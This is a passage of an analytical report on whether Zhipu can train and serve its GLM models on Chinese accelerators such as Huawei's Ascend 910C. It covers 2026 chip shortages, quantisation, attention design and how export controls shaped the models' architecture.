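One gigawatt is probably the site's eventual capacity. Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If cooling adds a fifth to that, one gigawatt could run about 550,000 chips. At an assumed price of 180,000 yuan each, they would cost about 100 billion yuan. Zhipu had raised only about 65 billion yuan from its listing and two later offerings by September 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* (2026). It could have leased chips instead of buying them, but the part of the site operating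 in July was probably much smaller than a gigawatt.

Even a small part of these chips would be enough to train a flagship model. If Huawei's 910Cs ran as efficiently as its 910Bs did, 10,000 of them could pretrain a model like GLM-5 in about two months. Zhipu already had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, which TechNode counts as domestic computing capacity. So by mid-2026 Zhipu probably had enough Chinese chips for such a run, if it could spare them from serving customers.

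Zhipu needed the same chips for training and for serving customers. TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported in August that Zhipu was adding more than 50,000 Chinese chips as its registered API users (developers who connect their own software to its models) approached 7 million. At least some of the new chips were probably for serving those users.

Zhipu's plans for the money it raised in September could cover both training and serving models on Chinese chips. It set aside about 60 percent of the proceeds, or HK$23.5 billion, for its next models and for training and serving infrastructure. The plans include adapting chips, writing operators, improving the links within clusters, and buying and leasing computing from several sources. Large training runs on Chinese chips would require this work, but serving requires much of it too, and Zhipu doesn't name any chips.

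Zhipu's next model may be a harder test of Chinese accelerators. Yicai's *AI进化速递* (2026) reported on 23 November that Zhipu could release a model with 3 trillion parameters in December, and Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* also mentions a significantly larger successor to GLM-5.4. Training a single copy of a 3-trillion-parameter model with Muon takes about 36 terabytes of memory, which is all the memory of about 280 Ascend 910Cs. Zhipu has not said where it is training the model.

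### Other Chinese developers

DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, but could not complete a successful run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips for training.

Reports from 2026 are more encouraging. In June the delivery company Meituan completed the full training of its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Chi and Xu in the state-run Global Times. ByteDance confirmed that it had pretrained its Seed-OSS series of open models on Chinese chips and said the experience would help with larger runs.

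China Telecom's model is the closest in size to GLM-4.5. In early December the company released Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters and activates about 17 billion. It trained the model entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, according to media reports that Chi and Xu cite. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's architecture to suit the chip's weak vector performance and tuned the training software, which together raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent. For three days in late November, the company livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 chips during training. At the efficiency Huawei reached with Pangu Ultra MoE, a cluster of this size could pretrain GLM-4.5 in about seven weeks.

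Chi and Xu do not give token counts, utilisation or failure rates for any of these runs, and a state newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese chips favourably. But several companies have independently reported such runs, and Huawei's technical paper describes in detail how one of them worked. Zhipu could therefore probably train a model of GLM-4.5's size on Chinese chips by late 2026, if it had enough of them and was willing to redesign its software and perhaps the model.

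Supply remains a problem even for developers that work closely with Chinese chipmakers. MiniMax, whose M4 model runs on Ascend, redesigned the model's architecture because it was short of computing power. At the launch in December 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, rated M4 only 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it.

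## Can Zhipu serve its models on Chinese accelerators?

Zhipu already serves at least one large model entirely on Chinese accelerators. It says that more than 100,000 of them handle all requests to its own service for GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, at about the same cost per token as on Nvidia's GPUs. Zhipu has not disclosed the chips' makers, speed or power use, so outsiders cannot check the cost. The added chips helped end a shortage of computing power that had limited Zhipu's sales since January, although the company was also raising its prices steeply at the time.

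### Why serving moves first

Serving needs fewer connected chips and less software work than training, and it is also less risky to move. A company can send 1 percent of its requests to the new chips, compare the answers with those from its Nvidia servers, and switch back if something is wrong. A small numerical error spoils at most one answer, whereas in training it can build up. For example, inconsistent operators ruined GLM-5's reinforcement learning within a few steps, and they included the type that SGLang, a widely used serving program, runs for ordinary requests.

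Serving a model has two stages that place different demands on a chip. During prefill, the model processes thousands of prompt tokens at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory in many calculations, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. During decoding, the model generates the answer one token at a time. With 8-bit weights, it then performs only two operations per user for each byte it fetches, a multiplication and an addition. An Ascend 910C can do about 240 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so serving a single user would leave more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity idle. Operators therefore decode for many users at once.

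When the same chips handle both prefill and decoding, a long prompt can delay answers already being generated. Zhipu had this problem during reinforcement learning on agent tasks, where the model keeps rereading long histories, and solved it by putting prefill and decoding on separate servers, according to *GLM-5*. The prefill servers then have to send the key-value cache over the network to the decoding servers. *GLM-5/GLM-5.1*, a user guide for vLLM, another popular serving program, describes the same arrangement for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei is building one version of its next-generation chip for prefill and another, with faster memory, for decoding, as Alderson explains.

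### From Ascend to seven chip families

Zhipu made its GLM models compatible with Ascend chips in August 2025, a month after it released GLM-4.5. Compatibility doesn't show that the models ran fast on those chips or that Zhipu used them to serve customers. In September, Zhipu announced a version of GLM-4.6 that combined FP8 with 4-bit weights for Cambricon's chips, and Moore Threads ran the model in FP8 on its own GPUs.

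GLM-5 followed in February 2026 and supported seven chip families from the day of its release: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The *GLM-5* paper describes the adaptation work only for Ascend, and the other six may have received less of it. Outsiders can reproduce at least the Ascend deployment, because vLLM publishes complete commands for starting GLM-5 on Huawei's servers, which nobody did for GLM-130B.

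Most of the new kernels are for GLM-5's selective form of attention. One scores the earlier tokens and selects the highest-scoring ones, fetching data from memory while it calculates. Another retrieves the selected entries from the cache while computing attention over them. A third replaces 13 small operators that prepare the data for attention, and runs the chip's matrix units and its weaker vector units at the same time.

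Zhipu also adapted vLLM and SGLang. The accelerators prepare the next step while the server's CPU collects the token just generated. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the software reuses the cache stored for that text, loading it from the server's main memory if necessary. This saves a lot of prefill for coding agents, which resend the whole conversation at every turn.

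Drafting several tokens at once also suits these chips, because it uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle during decoding. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with three drafting layers that share one set of parameters, so together they take no more memory than a single layer. In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5 averaged 2.76 tokens per step, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The paper doesn't give tokens per second for any Chinese chip. It claims that a single Chinese server performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves the cost of serving long texts. Two H200s could not hold GLM-5's weights at 4 bits, so the phrase probably means two GPU servers. Zhipu doesn't specify the GPUs, the workload or the prices, so the comparison is of little use.

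### Fitting 744 billion parameters on one server

GLM-5's 744 billion parameters take 744 gigabytes at 8 bits each and 372 gigabytes at 4 bits. For Ascend, Zhipu used 4-bit weights for the experts, which make up most of the model, and 8-bit weights for attention and the remaining layers. The intermediate results (activations) use 8 bits throughout. SGLang's documentation lists the mixed-precision version of GLM-5.1, which has as many parameters as GLM-5, at 420 gigabytes.

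Rounding to so few bits works badly when a few numbers are much larger than the rest, because the steps must be wide enough to cover them. Zhipu used QuaRot, which multiplies the numbers by a rotation matrix to spread the large values over many positions. The opposite rotation cancels the effect elsewhere in the calculation. Zhipu reports no significant loss of accuracy but gives no test scores for the mixed version.

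The vLLM guide shows how much the smaller weights help. Huawei's Atlas 800 A3 server has eight 910Cs and 1,024 gigabytes of memory, while the older A2 has eight 910Bs and 512 gigabytes. The last column gives the longest text that each example configuration allows, though other settings might allow somewhat more.

| Weights | Size (GB) | Servers | Total memory (GB) | Longest text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
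| 16-bit | about 1,510 | two A3 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| 8-bit | about 750 | two A3 | 2,048 | 200,000 |
| 8-bit | about 750 | one A3 | 1,024 | 40,960 |
| Mixed 4- and 8-bit | about 420 | one A3 | 1,024 | 200,000 |
| Mixed 4- and 8-bit | about 420 | two A2 | 1,024 | 131,072 |
| Mixed 4- and 8-bit | about 420 | one A2 | 512 | 32,768 |

(The sizes are slightly larger than 744 billion parameters would suggest. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* counts about 753 billion in the files of GLM-5.2, probably because they include the drafting layer.)

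Zhipu says it used 4-bit weights to fit GLM-5 on one A3 server. According to vLLM, the 8-bit version also fits, but it can only handle texts a fifth as long. On an A3, then, the 4-bit version's advantage is room for long conversations, which coding agents need. The 4-bit version also runs on a single A2 server, though it can handle only two requests at a time there, compared with eight on the A3.

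Smaller weights also speed up decoding, because on a busy server the chips have to read nearly all the experts at every step. Eight 910Cs can read about 25.6 terabytes per second, so a step takes at least 29 milliseconds with 8-bit weights and 16 milliseconds with the mixed version.

### Training for 4-bit weights

Zhipu also prepared GLM-5 for 4-bit weights during training. To convert a weight *w* to INT4, the software divides it by a step size *s*, rounds the result to one of the 16 whole numbers from −8 to 7, and multiplies by *s* again when it needs the weight:

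*w* → *s* × round(*w*/*s*)

With a step of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.047 rounds to 0.04. If the weights are rounded only after training, training has not adjusted them to limit the effect of the rounding errors. In quantisation-aware training, the model makes its predictions with the rounded weights while the optimizer adjusts a more precise copy, so training favours weights that still work well after rounding.

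Zhipu did this during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. It wrote a kernel that performs the rounding both in training and in the later conversion, so the two results match bit for bit. The rounding slows training, and Zhipu says the kernel reduces the delay. Zhipu doesn't report how much accuracy the procedure saved or whether it continued during reinforcement learning, when the model generated its answers in FP8.

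The only purpose given for this step in the paper is better accuracy at low precision, not preparation for Chinese chips. Nvidia servers also benefit from 4-bit weights. On eight H20s, these leave 396 gigabytes of memory free, while 8-bit weights leave almost none. For Ascend, Zhipu used a separate conversion tool from Huawei, and QuaRot changes the weights before the tool rounds them. A model trained to tolerate one kind of rounding may benefit less from that training when the rounding is different.

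### GLM-5.3-Flash on 100,000 chips

Zhipu designed GLM-5.3-Flash to be cheap to serve. It has 320 billion parameters (Global Times rounded this to 300 billion) and activates 18 billion of them per token, according to 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布今日上线并开源多模态模型GLM-5.3-Flash*. GLM-4.5 is about the same size but activates 32 billion per token and has 92 layers, compared with 45 in the new model. Some of the attention in GLM-5.3-Flash is linear, so it condenses earlier text into a fixed-size running summary instead of looking back at every token. Per layer, this design needs a third of the attention arithmetic of GLM-5.3 and less than a quarter of the cache.

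At 8 bits, the weights take 320 gigabytes, so even a server with eight 910Bs would have almost 200 gigabytes left over. An operator could serve the model on many small groups of chips and would need few fast links between servers.

Before the release, Zhipu offered the model anonymously as Ox Alpha on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two platforms popular with programmers. Global Times reported that it handled 62 trillion tokens there, all on Chinese chips. Zhipu wrote in its technical documentation that the service ran on more than 100,000 of these chips, with efficiency and cost per token "comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia GPUs".

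The volume confirms that the service worked at a very large scale but is a poor measure of efficiency. If the 62 trillion tokens came in a single week and all 100,000 chips took part, each chip handled about 1,000 tokens per second. At two operations per activated parameter, that is 37 TFLOP/s, or 5 percent of a 910C's peak. The real efficiency could be much lower, because the total probably includes prompts, and much of their text may have come from the cache with hardly any calculation. It could also be much higher if the chips were idle for part of the week.

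The Chinese outlet LatePost named Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon as possible suppliers, but Zhipu would not confirm this. Zhipu also published no throughput or power figures and did not say which Nvidia GPUs it meant. An H20, an H200 and a current Nvidia chip would be very different benchmarks.

Outside tests have measured only how fast the service answers a user. gmagazine calls Zhipu's service slow, citing the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which recorded 48.7 tokens per second after a 1.52-second wait for the first token. Alderson also found it noticeably slower than the services of Western companies that run the same weights. The chips may still be efficient, because an operator can serve more users per chip by making each user wait longer. Nobody has published a test of total output per chip, which is needed to calculate the cost.

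### What a comparable cost could mean

The hardware cost of a token is the hourly cost of a chip divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour, so a slower chip can match a faster one on this measure if it is cheap enough. In October 2026 an H200 cost about 750,000 yuan in China, going by the unofficial price of an eight-chip server. Huawei's 910C, at the price of 180,000 yuan assumed earlier, would need only 24 percent of the H200's output to match it on purchase cost. A year before, when the server cost about a third as much, it would have needed 72 percent. Zhipu's claim may therefore be true in China, where export controls and Beijing's import limits have made Nvidia chips scarce, but false elsewhere.

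The Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. Alderson assumes that Zhipu used Huawei chips, and estimates that a 910C draws about 600 watts and Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, about 2,000. According to the published specifications, Rubin does two to three times as much work per watt. He guesses that the real gap is about five times, because the 910C has less memory for serving many users at once and its software is less mature. Power normally makes up 10 to 20 percent of the cost of running a cluster, so using five times as much would raise its share to roughly half.

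Alderson acknowledges that these figures are rough. He puts the 910C's memory at 96 gigabytes, but Huawei's A3 servers have 128 per chip, so he probably exaggerates the memory problem. He also compares the 910C with a chip that Zhipu cannot legally buy. Still, his estimate is a reason to doubt that Zhipu's costs could match those of a foreign company that can freely buy Nvidia's latest products at ordinary prices.

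### The shortages of 2026

Zhipu had strong reasons to use more chips, whatever their origin. Its GLM Coding Plan, a monthly subscription for programmers, sold faster than the company could add computing power. After the release of GLM-4.7, Zhipu announced that from 23 January it would limit new subscriptions to 20 percent of the usual daily number, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*.

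The release of GLM-5 made the shortage much worse. On 12 February Zhipu raised the price of the plan by at least 30 percent for new subscribers, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. The price rose by more than 100 percent abroad, and new subscriptions still sold out quickly. In a letter to customers on 21 February, described in UDN's *陸AI大模型智譜就GLM Coding Plan出問題致歉 並推補償方案*, the company apologised and admitted that it had not expanded fast enough for the traffic. Only subscribers to the most expensive tier had full access to GLM-5. Middle-tier subscribers could run into limits at busy times, and those in the cheapest tier had to wait until after the Chinese New Year holiday. Zhipu offered refunds to both groups.

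Zhipu's managers later told investors that demand for its models had grown tenfold after GLM-5 and had used up the company's spare computing power within about a week of the release. The company had to stop selling the Coding Plan for a time, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*. Adapting GLM-5 to seven chip families evidently did not prevent the shortage, because the company also needed enough of those chips installed in data centres.

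Sales reopened on 31 July, and Zhipu credited the expansion of its infrastructure. 吕 (2026) reported this explanation in *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*, along with news of the company's one-gigawatt data centre. On 12 August, TechNode reported the activation of more than 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were part of the fleet that served GLM-5.3-Flash two weeks later, roughly half of that fleet was new.

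The price had also gone up again. The middle tier of the Coding Plan now cost 538 yuan a month, 3.6 times the earlier 149 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*). The increase must have put off many customers, so the reopening alone doesn't show that Zhipu had enough chips for everyone who had wanted to subscribe at the old price.

But higher prices can't account for the whole improvement, because Zhipu was also serving far more tokens. According to its half-year report, as covered in VietTimes' *Vì sao cổ phiếu công ty AI thuộc nhóm “Lục Tiểu Hổ”*, the number of tokens its platform handled had risen more than 40-fold since the start of the year, while the average API price roughly doubled. Better software and more use of the cache may have made part of that growth possible. For instance, Zhipu reports that it tripled the overall serving performance of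 GLM-5.3-Flash. The rest required more hardware, and the company hasn't disclosed how much of that hardware was Chinese in the first half of the year.

On a call on 16 September, Zhipu's managers said that computing power was no longer the main short-term limit on revenue growth. Yicai's *智谱电话交流会：算力初具规模* (2026) reported that Zhipu had raised $4 billion in July and another $5 billion on 11 September, both largely to expand its capacity. Chips bought with the September money could hardly have been running five days later, so the statement was partly a forecast. Zhipu also had a motive for making it, because it wanted investors to expect fast growth. On the same call, it raised its target for annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion.

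Other companies' hardware should take over some of the work of serving Zhipu's models. Zhipu has agreed to share revenue with several large Chinese and foreign cloud companies, and the foreign ones will host GLM models for their own customers, presumably on whatever chips they have, including Nvidia's.

The managers also gave an example of how much capacity they thought Zhipu needed. It would spend 30 billion yuan on 100,000 PFLOP/s of computing power, which is about 130,000 Ascend 910Cs if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. Serving would get 60 percent of it and training 40 percent. If customers used all the serving capacity at full price, Zhipu would take in 40 billion yuan a year. With only 10 billion yuan of investment, they said, Zhipu would have too little capacity for either serving or training. The company set aside about 20 billion yuan of the September money for models and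 infrastructure, not counting what was left from July.

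## Would Zhipu have chosen differently with unrestricted chips?

With unrestricted chips, Zhipu would probably still have built GLM-4.5 as an MoE model of about the same size. It would have run more experiments first, and it might have made the model sparser. The evidence that chips shaped the design is stronger for the next model, GLM-5. Zhipu changed the number of attention heads in that model because it thought DeepSeek's number suited the H800 but not other hardware.

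Scarcity caused by export controls may have made GLM-4.5 smaller, sparser or more efficient than it would otherwise have been. Testing this means comparing the real Zhipu with a hypothetical one that had the same money, staff and competitors in 2025 but could buy or rent any Nvidia chip at the world price. Comparing Zhipu with OpenAI would mix the effect of the controls with the effect of having much less money.

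Hardware shortages can affect a model's size, sparsity and efficiency in different ways, so each needs a separate test. A company short of computing power has reason to build a sparser model, but slow links between chips are a reason to build a less sparse one. A shortage of memory favours a smaller model.

Prices suggest that the controls mattered less in 2025 than they do now. The unofficial Chinese price of a server with eight H200s was about $300,000 in October 2025, close to the price abroad, and tripled over the following year. Suppliers may still have charged Zhipu more than other customers because it was on the Entity List.

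### Which choices came before the controls

Zhipu was interested in sparse models before the controls. Some of its researchers built the mixture-of-experts model WuDao 2.0 in 2021, and in August 2022 the Tsinghua group was planning to add experts to GLM-130B. The first country-wide controls on AI chips came that October. Zhipu then kept its GLM series dense for almost three years, until *GLM-4.5*.

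If the chip shortage had been Zhipu's main reason for adopting sparse models, it should have switched sooner. It released GLM-4.5 seven months after DeepSeek-V3, which fits better with Zhipu following a successful example. But Zhipu may hardly have noticed the shortage before 2024, when its spending on computing for research rose fivefold.

Zhipu's preference for models of moderate size also began early. In April 2022, the team chose a size for GLM-130B that would fit on one server. Zixuan Li, the product director, has said that WuDao 2.0 was so large partly because the group did not yet know how to shrink a model or find high-quality data, which would make smaller models a sign of progress.

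Most of the efficiency measures in GLM-4.5 came from people who could buy any chip they could afford.

| Method used in GLM-4.5 | Published by | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts in language models | Google | 2017 |
| Drafting tokens and checking them in one run | Google | 2022 |
| Grouped-query attention | Google | 2023 |
| Training a model to predict several tokens ahead | Meta | 2024 |
| Muon optimizer | Keller Jordan, a US-based researcher | 2024 |
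| Balancing the load on experts without an extra penalty in training | DeepSeek | 2024 |

Developers had reason to invent and use these methods even without a chip shortage, but a shortage could have made Zhipu more eager to adopt them.

The January 2025 listing probably came too late to affect GLM-4.5's basic design, since Zhipu released the model only 193 days later. If pretraining took 90 days and the later phases six weeks, about two months remained for design. Architecture experiments usually take longer than that. Li told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that Zhipu tests ideas on models with 9 or 30 billion parameters and that 90 percent of the experiments fail. He did not expect Zhipu to put the experiments then under way into practice in 2026.

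Some details of GLM-4.5 changed late, since the optimizer setting from Moonshot dates from February 2025. A licence became necessary to buy H20s in April, when pretraining was probably already running. But the country-wide controls of 2022 and 2023 were in force throughout the design period, so timing alone cannot rule them out as a cause.

### What other developers built

Developers with free access to chips also chose MoE models in 2025, often sparser ones than Zhipu's. The table compares GLM-4.5 with three of these models and with a Chinese model of similar size.

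| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters (billion) | Activated parameters (billion) | Activated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | April 2025 | 400 | 17 | 4.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 117 | 5.1 | 4.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | December 2025 | 675 | 41 | 6.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu, China | July 2025 | 355 | 32 | 9.0% |
| Step-3 | StepFun, China | July 2025 | 316 | 38 | 12.0% |

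OpenAI had far more chips than Zhipu, yet it made gpt-oss-120b small enough to run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Mistral trained its model on 3,000 H200s, which Zhipu could not legally buy. Both companies wanted models that were cheap to run and easy for others to adopt.

These comparisons aren't fully independent, because Mistral and others could learn from DeepSeek's published designs. But Google was using MoE models long before DeepSeek existed, and Mistral released its first one in December 2023, a year before DeepSeek-V3.

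Chinese developers under the same country-wide controls also made very different choices. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has nearly three times as many parameters as GLM-4.5, although it took less compute to pretrain. The controls therefore did not force a Chinese startup to stop at GLM-4.5's 355 billion parameters. Moonshot was not on the Entity List, but Zhipu was listed when it later built a model twice the size of GLM-4.5.

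StepFun, a Shanghai startup, is a useful comparison because it explained how it designed a model for the chips available in China. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) calculates the cost of generating text on H800s, H20s, A800s and Ascend 910Bs. It estimates that Qwen3-235B is only 10 percent cheaper to run than DeepSeek-V3, despite having 65 percent fewer total parameters and 40 percent fewer activated ones. Step-3 is about 40 percent cheaper than either, even though it activates the most parameters of the three.

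Most of Step-3's advantage came from attention. StepFun also warned that very sparse models can run inefficiently on current hardware, and named DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick as possible examples. In StepFun's own test on Hopper GPUs, Step-3 generated 4,039 tokens per second per chip, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3. StepFun deliberately designed for weaker chips and ended up with a less sparse model than its competitors. If the controls affected GLM-4.5's sparsity at all, they may have reduced it.

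### Money, prices, customers and published designs

A lack of money explains much of what is attributed to chip scarcity. In 2024 Zhipu spent about one twenty-third as much as OpenAI on research computing, so even at world prices it could not have bought a similar number of chips. A podcast outline from AI Proem lists both computing power and capital among Zhipu's constraints in competing with other Chinese startups.

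When ChinaTalk asked why Zhipu did all its training in China, Li said the company's resources were limited. The hosts suggested renting chips in Malaysia or Singapore, which US rules still broadly allowed. Li answered that Zhipu was at an early stage and had to use what it had. A company with plenty of money but no access to good chips at home would have had a strong reason to train abroad. But foreign data centres might have refused a customer on the Entity List, and Li did not say whether Zhipu had asked.

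When discussing technical limits, Li said that more data could not get past the "wall" and that Zhipu needed a new architecture. The company's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told an interviewer quoted by Geopolitechs that the main bottleneck in AI changes over time, first from algorithms to the supply of data. Managers of a listed company may prefer not to discuss chips, but their answers fit Zhipu's stated reason for making GLM-4.5 deep, which was to improve its reasoning.

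Zhipu also needed low serving costs to compete on price. AI Proem's outline sums up its approach as "If Anthropic charges $200, we charge 200 yuan", or roughly one seventh as much. An MoE model with 32 billion activated parameters helps make such low prices possible on any chip. With unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Zhipu would have faced the same competitors and wanted the same saving.

Customers' hardware is another reason to limit a model's total size. According to Li, some Chinese companies refuse to send data to any outside provider and run models on their own chips. These installations brought in most of Zhipu's revenue in 2024. A model that fits on one server is much easier to sell to these customers than one that needs two.

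The controls could have limited GLM-4.5's size indirectly, through the servers its customers owned, but only if those customers would otherwise have bought H200s or newer chips. A server with eight H20s has more memory than one with eight H100s, but less than one with eight H200s. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, enough for a model twice the size of GLM-4.5 in FP8 with plenty of room left.

DeepSeek's publications gave Zhipu another reason to choose an MoE design. Zhipu took its method of balancing experts and its router function from DeepSeek's work. It also began publishing its flagship models after DeepSeek's R1 had shown, in Li's view, that a company could give away its weights and still earn money from them. The Business Times' *China’s Zhipu unveils new AI model, jolting race with DeepSeek* quotes an internal memo from early 2026 in which Jie Tang, Zhipu's chief scientist, called DeepSeek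 "a wake-up call."

Export controls may still partly explain the designs Zhipu borrowed from DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and worked hard to get around the slow links between them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If the controls influenced DeepSeek's designs, they also influenced Zhipu's indirectly, even if Zhipu had enough chips of its own.

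### How GLM-5 changed the design

GLM-5, released in February 2026, is a test of whether a shortage of chips had kept GLM-4.5 small. Zhipu did most of the work on GLM-5 in the second half of 2025, when it was still on the Entity List and its spending on research computing was probably flat or falling. Yet it doubled the total size to 744 billion parameters and made the model sparser.

Zhipu's chips could therefore probably have handled a model with more than 355 billion parameters. Zhipu may have started smaller because GLM-4.5 was its first MoE model in the series and a failed run would have been expensive. Better engineering could also have made the larger model possible on much the same chips. For GLM-5, Zhipu divided the gradients among more chips and moved some intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory.

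Zhipu also cut the number of layers from 92 to 80, expressly to reduce communication between experts. (The architecture table in *GLM-5* adds up to 78, plus the layer that drafts extra tokens.) With 75 MoE layers, GLM-5 makes 150 exchanges of data per token, 16 percent fewer than GLM-4.5. But its vectors are longer, so by the formula used for GLM-4.5, it still sends about 5.5 megabytes per token between four servers. The cut saves time because each exchange starts with a delay, and there are fewer exchanges.

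Using fewer layers may have weakened GLM-5's reasoning. Before fine-tuning, it scored 68.8 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 79.4 for GLM-4.5. But it did much better on coding tests, and Zhipu also changed the data and attention, so the lower math score may not be due to the number of layers. Communication between chips also slows training on unrestricted hardware. It slows training more on the H800, which has slower links, but Zhipu doesn't mention those links or say which chips it had in mind.

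The third change was GLM-5's use of sparse attention, a selective form of attention that Zhipu took from DeepSeek. Zhipu reports that it cuts attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Zhipu also tried other ways to reduce this computation on a 9-billion-parameter model. Limiting every second layer to nearby text lowered the score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, from 75 to 45 percent at 128,000 tokens. Even the best alternatives lost some accuracy, while sparse attention lost almost none in a similar test on another small model.

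Zhipu writes that sparse attention allowed it to train a larger model on more text. However, it added the method only after pretraining and mid-training, using about 23 billion tokens, or less than 0.1 percent of the total, so the method can't have reduced the compute used in those earlier phases. It saved compute in reinforcement learning and in serving, where coding agents work with very long texts. Any company that sells such agents would want those savings.

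### Why GLM-5 has fewer attention heads

The change to the attention heads is the clearest documented case of chips shaping a GLM model. The amount of arithmetic the heads do for each byte read from memory explains why.

In DeepSeek's design, which GLM-5 also uses, the model stores a compressed vector of 576 numbers for each earlier token in every layer. All the heads share this vector, which takes 1,152 bytes at 16 bits. When the model generates a new token, each head compares its query with all 576 numbers to score the earlier token. It then adds 512 of the numbers to a running total, weighted by the score. Each number requires a multiplication and an addition, so the work per head is

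2 × (576 + 512) = 2,176 operations

With DeepSeek's 128 heads, this comes to about 278,500 operations for 1,152 bytes read from memory, or 242 operations per byte. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) compares this figure with the number of operations different chips can perform in the time they take to read one byte. An H800 can perform 295, so its arithmetic units finish just before the next data arrives. DeepSeek could therefore use 128 heads, but not many more, without slowing generation.

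An H20 can perform only 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The arithmetic for 128 heads takes 6.5 times as long as reading the cache, so it limits the speed of generation. The same design makes almost full use of an H800 but leaves most of an H20's memory bandwidth idle.

Zhipu cut the number of heads in GLM-5 from 96 to 64 and increased the size of each from 192 to 256 numbers. This reduced the operations needed per byte from 181 to 121. Training uses separate keys and values for each head, so the computation it requires depends on the number of heads multiplied by their size, which stayed about the same. In Zhipu's tests, the change barely affected quality. The score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 51.8 to 51.3 percent.

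The benefit of using 64 heads instead of 96 depends on the chip and on whether the model drafts extra tokens. If the model checks two tokens in one step, it does twice as much arithmetic but reads the cache only once. The table shows the theoretical reduction in attention time.

| Chip | Operations per byte | One token per step | Two tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 295 | none | 19% |
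| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 240 | none | 33% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 200 | none | 33% |
| Nvidia A800 | 156 | 14% | 33% |
| Nvidia H20 | 37 | 33% | 33% |

The H20 gains the most, but even the H800 benefits when the model uses drafting, as GLM-5 does. The saving would disappear on many chips if an operator split the attention heads across a server's chips, because each chip would still read the whole cache but do only part of the arithmetic. On Ascend, Zhipu has each chip calculate attention for its own group of users, so the saving applies there. The saving affects only part of the time needed to generate a token, because sparse attention already limits how much of the cache the model reads.

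Meng and Pan, who work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, tested this mismatch. They converted a version of DeepSeek-V3 to a form of attention that does less arithmetic per byte and ran it on eight H20-3e chips, a version of the H20 with faster memory. The converted model generated 22 to 35 percent more text than it did with DeepSeek's usual method. Attention designed for the H800 is therefore a handicap on a chip that Nvidia made to comply with later US rules.

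Zhipu does not say which other hardware it meant. It could be H20s, Chinese chips, or the various Nvidia chips that foreign companies use to serve GLM models. The H100, which unrestricted developers used widely, has the same balance of arithmetic and memory as the H800. If Zhipu had served its models only on H100s, drafting would still have given it a reason to cut the number of heads, but without drafting it would have had none. The change shows that Zhipu adapted its model to a variety of chips, but it doesn't prove that export controls were the reason. It also concerns serving, so it is weak evidence about any shortage of chips for training.

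### What the later models add

Zhipu reused the GLM-5 base for much of 2026. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* reported in August that GLM-5.3 had the same base of roughly 700 billion parameters as GLM-5.2, released in June. Improving a finished model takes much less compute than pretraining a new one, so a company short of chips would do this. It is also the quickest way to release a new model every two months.

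Zhipu returned to a smaller size for GLM-5.3-Flash. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* traces several of the model's parts to other Chinese developers. Thirty-four of its 45 layers use a form of linear attention from Moonshot, and the rest use DeepSeek's attention. The paths that carry data from layer to layer also follow a DeepSeek design. A year after GLM-4.5, Zhipu was still borrowing published designs and still offering a model of about the same total size, even though it could build much larger ones. It evidently saw a market for cheap models as well as powerful ones.

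GLM-5.4 saves memory but does more arithmetic. It runs 28 layers twice, which adds depth without adding parameters, and Zhipu told Mynavi News that the model matches the intelligence of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If GLM-5.4 has the same 78 layers as GLM-5, each token now passes through the equivalent of 106, which adds roughly a third to the arithmetic. Repeating layers also adds exchanges between experts, which Zhipu had tried to reduce in GLM-5. This design makes sense for a company whose servers are short of memory, or one that wants a better model without pretraining a larger one, but it would be a poor way to cope with a shortage of computing power.

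Zhipu's planned model with 3 trillion parameters, called GLM-5.5 in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026), would come 17 months after GLM-4.5 and be more than eight times its size. Since GLM-4.5, Washington has tightened its rules on rented chips, but Zhipu has raised billions of dollars and installed large numbers of Chinese chips. Its models have grown along with its money and total computing capacity, even though its legal access to Nvidia's best chips has not improved.

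### Do the controls slow Chinese developers or make them more efficient?

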